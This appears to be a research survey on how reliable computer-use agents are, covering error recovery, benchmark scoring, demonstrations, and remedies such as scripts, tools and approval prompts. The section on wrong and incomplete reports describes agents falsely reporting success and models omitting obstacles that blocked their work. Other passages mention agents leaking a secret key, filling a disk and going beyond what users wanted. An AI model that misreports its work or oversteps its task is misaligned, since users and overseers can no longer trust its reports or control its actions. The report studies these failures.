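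In the second version, the researchers told the agent to go back and gave it a screenshot of the state to restore. In most variants they also gave it a history or a summary of that history. Recovery rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across Linux and Windows. Three general models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most. This version tests only whether the agent can restore a state chosen for it, because the agent no longer has to notice the error or work out where to return to.

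Models trained specifically for computer use gained less. After a single wrong step on *OSWorld*, EvoCUA-32B restored the earlier state in at most 4.4% of cases across four settings, even with the instruction. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another specialised model, restored the earlier state in 26.7% to 31.7% of cases, so any such effect must vary with the training.

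The researchers then added recovery to full *OSWorld* tasks. A separate cloud model, Qwen3.6-Plus, watched for errors and chose which earlier step to return to, and the agent's own model tried to get back there. Qwen3.5-9B completed 39.4% of the tasks without recovery and between 40.2% and 44.3% with it, depending on how much history the model received. In a comparison of four models using the same type of history, Claude's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while UI-TARS's fell from 17.3% to 15.7% and EvoCUA's from 54.9% to 51.6%. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. Qwen3.5-9B's rise to 44.3% is more convincing, but a local user would still need a replacement for the cloud model.

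A failed recovery can leave the agent worse off because the harness then sends it a message that the environment has been restored. In one run, the agent scrolled to find Times New Roman in a font list, although the list was gone and a terminal covered the window. A text-reading agent would have a better chance of noticing this because the snapshot would contain no font list, but it would still have to rely on the snapshot over the message.

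### Going back several steps

Recovery from mistakes is worth improving because good recovery saves work. For 83 failed runs by EvoCUA-32B, Bang and colleagues rebuilt an earlier state by replaying the recorded actions, then let the agent continue from there. With the same number of retries, the agent completed more tasks by continuing from the earlier state than by starting over, especially when it had few retries.

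An ordinary agent can't count on such a replay, since it may be unable to reset the program to its starting point. In *BEAP-Agent*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had an agent go back through the interface instead. They argue that undoing only the last step usually isn't enough, because the agent recognises most errors several steps after making them. When their agent reaches a dead end, it returns to an earlier screen that still has untried options, records the failed path, and makes a new plan.

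GPT-4o planned and tracked progress, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B carried out the actions from screenshots. The agent backtracked at least once on 35.8% of *OSWorld* tasks. It reached a valid earlier state in 65.5% of its attempts, which took 2.72 steps on average. But the overall score was 28.2% with backtracking and 26.3% without it, a difference of about seven tasks out of 369.

One reason may be that a new attempt can fail too. Another is that GPT-4o judged from the screen whether the agent had got back, so the 65.5% may include states with hidden changes. Removing the component that tracks progress lowered the score more, to 23.6%. With these older models, tracking progress seems to have mattered at least as much as being able to go back.

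### Detours and loops

Agents can also recover from mistakes without the final score showing it. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the screens of ten Android apps and the actions that connect them. They then used these maps to trace 3,718 runs of 169 tasks in their benchmark, GraceBench. In 51.24% of the 1,294 successful runs, the agent left every valid route to the goal (a detour) or repeated actions without progress (a loop) at least once.

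The table shows five of the eleven models, all working from screenshots, with short instructions like those a user might give.

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps that were detours | Detours it returned from | Steps lost in runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cloud) | 63.9% | 18.6% | 58.1% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 70.7% | 42.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 23.7% | 38.1% | 83.0% | 50.4% |
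| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.9% | 29.1% | 68.4% | 75.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 80.0% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks but returned from the smallest share of its detours. A strong model avoids many easy mistakes, so the ones it does make may be harder to repair. UI-TARS spent half its steps off the path and had many small detours to return from, so its higher share doesn't mean it is better at recovery.

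Returning to a valid route on the map also doesn't guarantee success. The agent came back from every detour in 1,301 runs, but completed the task in only 408 of them. Among comparable runs, it succeeded 25.9% of the time when it returned within three steps and 12.8% of the time when it didn't. Each run had a limit of 15 actions, so a detour also used up steps the agent needed later.

Loops were a clearer sign of failure. They occurred in about 65% of failed runs but only 21% to 27% of successful ones, depending on the instructions. More than half of the failed component runs that Guan and colleagues examined also ended in repetition. The screen often stays the same during a loop, which gives the agent evidence that its actions aren't working. A text harness could detect identical snapshots with little computation, but it would also need a different action to try.

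### Actions that can't be undone

These tests measure recovery where mistakes do no lasting harm. *OSWorld* runs on virtual computers that researchers can reset, and Zhang and colleagues stopped their agents before payments, orders and changes to authorisations. On a user's own computer, an agent that emails the wrong person can't take the email back and can at most send a correction.

Whether an agent can undo an action often depends on whether the action has been committed. Before the agent submits an order form, it can correct every field. Afterwards, the browser's Back button may show the form exactly as it was, but the order still stands. This is another case where the screen matches an earlier one but the earlier state hasn't been restored.

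The Undo command usually reverses edits to a document, but not a sent message or a file that the agent has overwritten. Bang and colleagues describe an agent that tidies a folder as requested but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. If the agent uses Undo once too often, it removes some of the user's own work. Some programs name the command after the last edit, as in "Undo Typing", which lets a text-reading agent check what it is about to reverse.

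An element's name may not show whether its action is permanent. A button called "Delete" moves a file to the recycle bin in one program and erases it in another, but has the same role and name in both snapshots.

The hardest case is when an agent takes an action that is hard to undo and the result is unclear. Suppose the agent clicks "Place order" and the next snapshot still shows the form, with the button enabled. The click may have failed, or the shop's server may be slow. Clicking again is right if the click failed, but it could place a second order if the first went through. The agent should check the list of recent orders first, but this takes extra steps and a model that can identify the result as uncertain.

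### Wrong and incomplete reports of success

The user usually learns the result of a task from the agent's final message, which can be wrong because the agent has misjudged the state of the task. If an agent enters the right values but never presses Apply, it can see those values in the snapshot and report that it has changed the setting. The same happens if a custom switch shows the wrong state in the accessibility tree. In the backup example, the message "Automatic saving is now on, every 5 minutes" would be true, but it would leave out the change the user most needs to know about.

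An agent may also know about a problem and fail to report it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

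These are among the strongest cloud models, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give more complete reports. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Nobody seems to have tested whether such instructions work on small local models, or counted how often computer-use agents falsely report success.

A local agent can also leave an obstacle out of its final message without any deception. Suppose the agent can't find this week's sales file and uses last week's instead. If its note for that step reads only "opened sales file", and the harness has removed the older snapshots to save space, the model no longer has a record of the substitution when it writes its final message. The user receives a sales report with the wrong week's figures and has no reason to check them.

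## How well do demonstrations and benchmark scores predict daily use?

Most people first learn about a computer-use agent from a developer's video or a benchmark score. Neither shows how well the agent would work on their own computer, with their own files and accounts.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration video shows that the agent completed a task at least once. The developer chose the task and could record as many takes as necessary, then show viewers only a successful one. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

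The computer in the video may also be much less cluttered than the viewer's. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, recalls that Anthropic's first computer-use agent, in October 2024, ran only in a virtual computer with a limited browser and a few programs such as LibreOffice. The viewer's computer may have dozens of open tabs and a password manager that covers the login form. In a demonstration, someone may have signed in beforehand and can step in if an unexpected dialog appears.

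Editing a demonstration can hide waiting and wrong turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, states in a footnote that its clips are edited excerpts and that the times shown are those of the demonstration runs. The footnote doesn't give the number of attempts.

The controls may also be unusually easy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in recorded phone demonstrations that people's tasks tend to lead them to icons with better labels, which helps an agent that reads text.

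### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is better evidence than a demonstration because researchers fix the tasks beforehand and count the failures. But to compare agents fairly, they must test them all under the same conditions, which removes much of what makes a real computer difficult to operate.

*OS-Omni*, a benchmark from November 2026, restores the machine to a saved state before each task, adds the necessary data and arranges the windows. Of the 300 tasks, 180 use imitation services that the researchers built, including a bank and a shop. These stay the same from week to week, whereas a real bank's website might change.

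*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to *OSWorld*, is closer to ordinary work. The agent starts among existing files, messages and account records. But only 10 of the 108 tasks involve a situation that changes while the agent is working, for example because a new email arrives, and only 6 call for the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information. Two people also completed every task in advance, and the researchers removed any that remained ambiguous or impossible, whereas a user's own requests get no such check.

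A task score can also miss harm an agent causes while doing the task. In separate safety checks for *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a project to GitLab as requested, including a file that contained a secret key. Another noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

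About 15% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the checking program rejected a correct solution. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One *OSWorld* task, for instance, was to report the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

Correcting these errors makes a benchmark fairer to the model, but not always a better guide to daily use. Dong and colleagues count a task as broken if a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, blocks the agent. That is reasonable when comparing models, but a user whose agent is stuck at a CAPTCHA still doesn't get the task done. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often checking programs accept bad work.

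### Scores on short tasks

Cloud models have improved quickly on OSWorld-Verified. The table gives some of the record scores for single models, taken from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's official results. All five models worked without the accessibility tree.

| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
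| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The latest of these scores is well above the roughly 72% that people scored on the original *OSWorld* tasks. An agent that could also write code reached 90.2% in July 2026.

But these tasks are short, with a median of about two minutes for a person, and few involve more than two programs. Nine of the ten highest-scoring single models on Yutori's list have only one run, so their scores don't measure whether they would succeed on the same tasks again, as Pass^k does.

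Claude Fable 5 still failed about one task in seven. If faults in the benchmark caused a sixth of those failures, roughly the share in the *OSWorld* runs that Dong and colleagues audited, the model's own errors would still make it fail more than one task in ten. The benchmark's share could be larger for a strong model, because broken tasks remain as the model's own errors become rarer.

### Partial and strict scores on long tasks

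The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of these longer tasks in June 2026, the best result at the time.

A long task has many parts, so the benchmark checks an average of about 27 points at the end of each one. The strict score counts only tasks on which every check passes. The partial score also gives credit for the others. If s is a task's score, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark, calculates the two like this:

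```
Partial = 100 × (s1 + s2 + … + sN) / N
Strict  = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N
```

In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, find the receipts in the mail program, match them to bank charges, and get the employee's details from an older report. During the task, an email arrives that changes what the claim should contain.

In a simplified version with ten equally weighted checks, an agent that overlooked the email might pass nine, earning 90% with partial credit but zero with strict scoring. The employee would have submitted an incorrect claim and, without a list of the checks, would have to review the whole claim to find the mistake.

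An agent that completed 90% of every task but never finished one would have a partial score of 90% and a strict score of 0%. An agent that completed nine tasks in ten and made no progress on the tenth would score 90% on both. The second agent is far more useful, but the two have the same partial score.

The next table combines results from the benchmark's developers with later ones collected by Steel.dev.

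| Model or agent | Partial | Strict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | Official settings |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Official settings |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's harness |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular's own agent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

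The last two rows aren't directly comparable. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra only on the tasks that work without internet access, which are 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three points higher on this subset than on the full benchmark. Anthropic changed some tasks and their grading for Claude Fable 5.1, so its 41.7% may partly reflect an easier test. The highest strict score without such changes on Steel.dev's list is 32.0%.

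A higher partial score doesn't always mean more completed tasks. Simular Sai's partial score was six points higher than Muse Spark 1.3's, but it completed fewer tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used maximum reasoning effort instead of medium, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its strict score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

Scores also depend on how many steps the agent is allowed. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% with a 150-step limit and 49.1% with a 500-step limit. Changes to the harness can matter just as much. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more elaborate one.

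Success fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than about 2 hours and 43 minutes. Newer models may be able to complete longer tasks, but their published totals don't show how much longer.

The newest models may do better overall too. In late November 2026, Steel.dev had no score for GPT-6.2 Astra or for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) predicted in July that scores on *OSWorld 2.0* would climb as they had on the original, and results since then support that prediction.

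### Windows, Macs and live websites

Both versions of *OSWorld* run on Linux, while most people use Windows or a Mac. *OS-Omni* is a useful check because it has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, plus 12 that involve both a desktop computer and an Android phone. All the agents saw only screenshots. The last column also includes the iPhone and Android tasks.

| | Linux | Windows | macOS | Web | Desktop and phone | All tasks |
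|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 76.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 81.3% | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

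The three strongest models beat people on Linux but did much worse on Windows and macOS, where people did slightly better than on Linux. One likely reason is that many of the environments where developers train and test agents run Linux. A Linux score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a Mac. Agents that read screen text might have the same problem, since Muryn and colleagues found that many Mac programs have incomplete accessibility trees.

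Some of the failed runs would have done harm outside a test. In the imitation bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel service, another agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left one out.

The lowest scores may understate what the models can do. Qwen 3.8 Max, a much larger model than the 27B version, completed only 6.3% of the Linux tasks, while the older Qwen 3.7 Plus had scored 73.3% on OSWorld-Verified in May. The new tasks are harder, but such a large drop may also mean that the Qwen models and the harness worked badly together.

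Tests on live websites have a similar history of high scores followed by a harder test. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, and found that most agents of the time did much worse than earlier benchmarks had suggested. The best cloud models now do much better. The news site AIgazine reports that GPT-5.4, working from screenshots, scored 92.8% on the same benchmark. But these tests still don't include a user's own accounts and years of saved data.

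### Evidence from people's own computers

There is little evidence from daily use, and most of it comes from enthusiasts. Furze regularly uses Anthropic's browser extension to manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business administration. *On Computer Use* (2026) describes several months of working through a personal agent. One of the agent's jobs is to check a booking website for free places on a tour while the writer is driving.

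These accounts show that some people find agents useful for real work. But neither writer is a typical user, and people who gave up on an agent are less likely to write about it. A user can also learn which tasks the agent does well and give it only those. This makes the agent more useful, but the user's satisfaction then isn't evidence of a high success rate across all tasks.

Companies that run agents for customers have more experience, but they seldom publish their logs. At a 2026 conference that AI Engineer summarised, a speaker named Klein reported that reliable commercial browser agents often write code as well as operate the browser. For a repeated job, the agent can inspect the requests that a page sends to its server and write a script that sends them directly. Some of their reliability may therefore come from operating the interface less.

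The study by Kodandaram and colleagues is closer to a field trial, but it was small, and its agent was neither local nor text-only. No large study seems to have measured how often agents succeed on ordinary people's own computers.

### Is computer use solved?

Furze argues that the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra has "for the most part" solved computer use. In two years, agents have gone from a restricted research preview to commercial products that do increasingly complex tasks on people's own machines. He acknowledges that this has caused many problems, including incidents where agents went beyond what people wanted.

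Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), published two months earlier, describes agents as so unreliable, slow and expensive that it is easier to do the work yourself. The company is developing a rival approach that uses a separate, fast model to control the mouse and keyboard. Furze sells courses and advice on AI.

Newer results exceed the two main figures in the Steelman Labs article. The article gives 20.6% as the best completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0*, but the strict scores above now reach 32.0%, or 41.7% with Anthropic's changes. It also gives 26.2% as the best result on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise on Agents' Last Exam is weaker evidence about computer use, because graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks.

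Agents have become faster and cheaper too. In a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in June, while Simular reports $15.70 for its agent, which had a higher strict score.

Steelman Labs also argues, independently of these figures, that the best agents often avoid the interface. To book a hotel suite, for example, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address where the page sends bookings, and sent the reservation there directly. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, direct requests and files. Steelman Labs concludes that agents lack basic control of the mouse and keyboard, and that larger models won't fix this.

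The evidence on that conclusion is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that agents often fail at controls people handle easily, such as a slider with two handles. But *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents fail at long tasks because they forget constraints, miss new information, guess when they should ask, and don't check their work, not because they lack basic control. Dong and colleagues also found more failures in planning and checking than in carrying out actions. Scores have kept rising with newer general models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this direction is a "dead end".

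Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. Furze has a strong case that the best cloud agents are useful to a skilled person who chooses the tasks and can check the results. If "solved" means being able to hand over an hour or two of work and rely on getting it back complete, the strict scores support Steelman Labs, because even Claude Fable 5.1 failed to complete most of the tasks.

Furze's conclusion doesn't extend to local models because it is based on two of the strongest cloud models. Qwen 3.8 27B completed only 4 of the 300 tasks in *OS-Omni*, although the harness may have caused some of the failures. Holo3-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run on a powerful personal computer, scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified. But Wei and colleagues found that small models' scores on that benchmark transferred poorly to other programs, so Holo3 needs to be tested on new tasks.

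The complaints about reliability and speed fit local agents better, but the argument about avoiding the interface applies to them only partly. An agent whose harness only lets it click, type and select can't write a script or send a booking request directly. Cloud agents' scores on *OSWorld 2.0* therefore partly measure an ability that such an agent lacks.

A local user would also struggle to give an agent as many steps. At the 15 to 30 seconds per step estimated earlier for a desktop workstation, 500 steps would take about two to four hours.

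## Which remedies make these agents more dependable, and what do they cost?

Clearer instructions, reused plans and training on recovery each help some models. Developers can also change the harness, give the model less to do, or bring in a person or a stronger model when the model gets stuck. *WebFovea* (2026), a web agent that works from screenshots, illustrates how much the harness can matter. Its score on a hidden set of tasks rose from 31.0 on 29 August 2026 to 57.0 on 2 September. Between those dates, its developers mainly added a text search, a command to read text from the page, support for embedded frames, retries and a limit of 80 steps. One evaluation of 100 tasks cost $170 to $230 and returned only a total, so they tested individual changes on small sets of tasks and can't say how much each contributed.

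### Adding recognised text and images to the tree

*Tactile*, published in July 2026, fills gaps in the accessibility tree with text recognised in a screenshot. The harness merges both sources into a list of candidates, the things the agent could act on. Each candidate has an identifier, a role or some recognised text, a state, a position, the actions it supports and a note of where the information came from. An invented list might look like this:

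```
c1  button "Send"    enabled   press             [tree + recognised text]
c2  text "Export"              click (812, 640)  [recognised text]
c3  image region               click (400, 300)  [screenshot]
```

When a recognised word overlaps a button from the tree, the software can combine them, which may give an unnamed button a name. A word inside a canvas stays a separate candidate, and the agent can only click on its position. The software then ranks the candidates and gives the model a shortened list. Tree elements and recognised words are passed on as plain text, so they should also suit a local model that can't process images.

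The coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks with the tool and 41.1% without it. The tool raised completion from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where the important controls had useful entries in the tree, but only from 27.8% to 33.3% where they didn't. Recognised text therefore only partly made up for the information missing from a poor tree.

A second comparison, with four agents on 96 tasks, is weaker evidence. Codex's score rose from 38.5% to 50.0%, and that of an agent called Goose rose from 41.7% to 43.8%, a gain of two tasks. But each higher score counts the best of three runs of each task, including one without the tool, so it could not have come out lower. Three attempts will also usually beat one even if the tool does nothing. *Tactile* describes these figures as an upper bound.

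The extra time seems modest, at least on a Mac. Reading the tree during a Zoom task took 0.24 to 0.85 seconds, even with 468 elements on the screen, not counting text recognition. Text recognition still can't name the mail program's three icons, because they contain no text, and it has trouble with low contrast, unusual fonts and some languages. The ranking can also drop an element the agent needs later.

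### Bypassing the interface

Some programs accept commands directly, so the agent doesn't have to click. Osaurus's *Computer Use*, the manual for a Mac program whose agent mainly reads the accessibility tree, describes a helper for Finder, Safari, Mail and Notes. A small model on the user's computer writes a short script in AppleScript, Apple's automation language, and corrects it if it fails. The user sees the script before it runs, which is a useful safeguard for people who can read AppleScript. The manual calls scripts more reliable than clicking in these programs but gives no success rates.

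A small model may not use such commands well. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B a set of 120 tools, which are commands that do something directly, such as colouring a heading. Both versions also saw screenshots and could click as usual. Over five runs of 309 Linux tasks, the success rate of the version that reasons before it acts rose from 30.5% to 34.5% with the tools, while that of the version that doesn't reason fell from 25.4% to 19.5%.

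Not all of the first version's gain came from the tools. In the video player VLC, the model's score rose from 24.7% to 40.0% even though it never called a tool, and 16 of the 17 tasks had a suitable one. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. In the word processor, the model used tools on about half the tasks and its score fell from 51.3% to 45.2%, partly because it called tools with the wrong settings. No tool applied to 79 of the 309 tasks, and on the other 230 the model used one only 24% of the time.

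The researchers also tried rewarding tool use in training. The model then used tools on 33% of spreadsheet tasks instead of 3%, but didn't do any better on new tasks. A tool's report can also mislead the agent. For example, a find-and-replace command may return "success" after replacing nothing.

Tools also take up room in the prompt. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three kinds of web agent with and without tools and found that tools generally increased token use. Only one kind needed fewer steps with tools, and it had just a few fairly simple ones for each website. Keeping the list of tools short matters even more for a local agent with a small context window.

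### Who has to build the tools?

AppleScript works only where a program's developer has supported it. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* would move that work to a shared server between the operating system and the agent. The server would need one adapter each for Windows, macOS, Android and the web, and would translate their accessibility trees into a common vocabulary. An agent could then use the same four commands on every platform: focus an element, activate it, read it, or search the tree. It could request a single branch to save tokens, and the server would notify it when the interface changed, which would reduce the harness's guesswork about when to read the interface again.

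The researchers did not build a prototype of this design, and their comparison with other approaches rests on their own judgement. Platform and screen-reader developers would have to agree on the format and maintain the adapters. Harness developers would save the most work, because they could write one connection instead of four. The design would not speed up a slow tree or make a program with an empty tree usable.

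WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft are developing, gives the work to each website. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), a site can register tools with the browser, either in JavaScript or by adding labels to an ordinary form. An accounting site might offer this one, shown here in simplified form:

```
submit_invoice(supplier, number, amount, due_date)
```

The agent makes one call with four values, and the site's own code handles the remaining steps. The site can also ask the user to confirm a purchase or another sensitive action. Complex sites may need a lot of rewriting, and an agent has to visit a site to find out whether the site has any tools.

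Sites have been able to test WebMCP with real visitors since Chrome 149, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* gave 17 November 2026 as the end of the trial in Edge. The fullest record of the debate is W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), from a review by the web consortium's Technical Architecture Group. In it, Dominic Farolino of Google reports about 172 million registrations of JavaScript tools during the trial, but only about 20,000 of labelled forms. These figures don't show how many tasks were completed. He also cites tests in which WebMCP was three to eight times cheaper and four to five times faster than operating the page. Those are large savings for a slow local model, but they apply only on sites that have built the tools.

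WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, opposes the proposal, and by 21 September the reviewers had reached no consensus. One objection is that users never see the descriptions agents receive. Some reviewers would prefer to improve the web's existing markup, which would help both screen-reader users and agents that read the accessibility tree, without a new interface. Supporters answer that markup can't describe everything a modern web application does, and that an agent would still have to reread the page after every action.

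If a program offers no tools, scripts or useful accessibility tree, the agent has to go back to reading the screen and clicking. The same is true of any website whose owner sees no reason to provide them.

### Scripts that call a model when a step fails

Someone who does the same job every week doesn't need a model to work it out again each time. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDroid*, built an Android agent that turns a successful run into a script. The agent reads only the accessibility tree and runs on GPT-4o mini, a cloud model. The script has blanks for details that change, such as the time of an alarm, and it finds each element by up to six recorded features:

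| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifier set by the developer | 0.40 |
| Visible text | 0.20 |
| Description for screen readers | 0.15 |
| Type of element | 0.10 |
| Parent element | 0.10 |
| Position among neighbours | 0.05 |

For every element on the screen, the software calculates:

```
score = total weight of the features that match
        / total weight of the features recorded
```

It picks the element with the highest score, as long as that score is at least 0.5, or 0.3 if the screen has changed slightly. If an update changes a button's text and description, the other four features still match, so the button scores 0.65 and the script carries on. If the update also changes the identifier, the score drops to 0.25, and the script calls the model for that step. If the script needs more than two such calls in a row or five in total, the model takes over the whole task.

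The same arithmetic can pick the wrong element. Two Delete buttons in an inbox usually have the same identifier, text, description and type, which make up 85% of the weight. If the message the user wanted to delete is already gone, the button beside another message could score 0.85, and the script would delete the wrong message unless its separate screen check caught the difference.

Over 150 runs of 15 kinds of task, the agent with scripts succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the same model working step by step. The agent with scripts also needed about half as many model calls. *SkillDroid* reports that scripts succeeded in all 79 runs, but this excludes 29 runs in which a script broke down and the model took over. The model completed 22 of those, so 101 of the 108 runs that began with a script (94%) succeeded.

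A script also has to be copied from a successful run, and creating a contact failed in all 13 attempts, with and without the script system. For each kind of task, the researchers had also written a program that checked the result and notified the model if it had stopped too early. Few users could write such a program for their own tasks.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRPA*, had models write more general scripts, with conditions and loops, from several runs of the same kind of task. They tested GPT-5 on 116 kinds of Android task, with screenshots and a list of elements:

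| Method | Success | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, step by step | 74.1% | 142,500 | 8.6 |
| Scripts alone | 70.7% | 6,200 | 2.7 |
| Scripts that passed their checks, agent for the rest | 75.9% | 30,600 | 4.4 |

The scripts alone completed only four fewer tasks than the agent, using about 4% of the tokens. Unlike the blind recordings of D'Oro and colleagues, they still worked when the phone's state varied, presumably because they look for elements by their properties. The token counts exclude the tokens used to write the scripts. *AutoRPA* also warns that weaker models may not be able to write them. A local user could have a cloud model write a script once, using made-up data, and then run the script at home. Neither study tested desktop programs, where such scripts would matter most to a local user.

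### Checks after each action

Osaurus reads the screen again after every action and records whether the view changed, nothing changed, or the action failed. When the model reports that a task is finished, Osaurus accepts the report only if one of these checks showed a change. Otherwise, the model gets one chance to check again, and if it still can't show a change, Osaurus ends the run and marks it as given up.

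This should catch an agent that clicks an unresponsive button and reports success. It wouldn't help the user whose agent turned off backups while setting up automatic saving, because every click changed the screen. To catch that mistake, the harness would have to compare the result with the user's goal, including what the user wanted left unchanged.

Small models often report success when they have failed. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the version of the 8B model that reasons did this on 21.7% of all tasks, and the version that doesn't reason did it on 33.0%. Checking whether anything on the screen changed would stop only some of these false reports. A program that tests the saved result would stop more, but someone has to write it.

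Checks before an action, like the one Jiang and colleagues added, catch pages that have changed since the agent last read them, but they can also stop the agent needlessly. Reading the page again takes time, though comparing two text snapshots doesn't require the model.

### Asking the user first

Osaurus sorts actions into four kinds: reading, navigating, editing, and "consequential" ones such as sending, deleting or buying. By default it reads and navigates without asking, but it requests approval before any edit or consequential action. Each request shows the program, the element and any text the agent wants to type. In a looser setting called Trusted, it asks only about consequential actions, although password managers, System Settings and similar programs always require approval.

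The harness classifies buttons partly by their names. It always treats "Delete" as consequential, but it may treat a button with only an icon as an edit, so under the looser setting an agent could click the mail program's unnamed wastebasket without asking. The agent would ask under the default setting, but the user would have to look at the screen to see which icon it was about to click.

The default is safer but takes a lot of the user's attention. On a form like Vardanyan's, with 28 fields, the agent could ask for approval 28 times before it reached the Submit button. The user also has to keep the chat window open, because the run ends if there is nowhere to show the request. After twenty routine requests, many people will probably approve the next one without reading it.

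The values would be easier for the user to check if the agent asked for confirmation once, at the end, with all of them on one page. *Tactile* suggests a similar process for risky actions: find the control, prepare a draft, verify it, and only then submit. This works for a form with a Submit button, but not in a program that saves each field as soon as the agent fills it in.

Osaurus also stops a run after 24 steps or five minutes, not counting the time the user spends answering questions. A local model that takes 15 to 30 seconds per step, as estimated earlier, can complete only 10 to 20 steps in five minutes. The limit keeps a looping agent from doing much damage, but it also rules out longer jobs on a slow computer.

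### Plans that a person can repair

A user who approves single clicks may not notice that the agent has misunderstood the whole task. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, published in July 2026, let the user see and edit the agent's plan while it works. The agent sees screenshots. At any moment, its plan has two parts:

```
plan = (completed steps, pending steps)
```

The user can correct the agent by editing a step, typing an instruction such as "use the supplier dropdown on the left, not the archived list", or drawing on the screenshot. A correction can change the pending steps but not the record of completed ones, so the agent doesn't start the job again. The system also proposes a repair if the agent repeats its actions and the screen stays the same.

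The researchers chose 38 *OSWorld* tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed. Working alone, the agent didn't fully complete 26 of them. It then retried those 26 while one researcher corrected it, an average of 2.04 times per task. This time it completed 17, partly completed 6 and failed 3. Each correction took less than 30 seconds.

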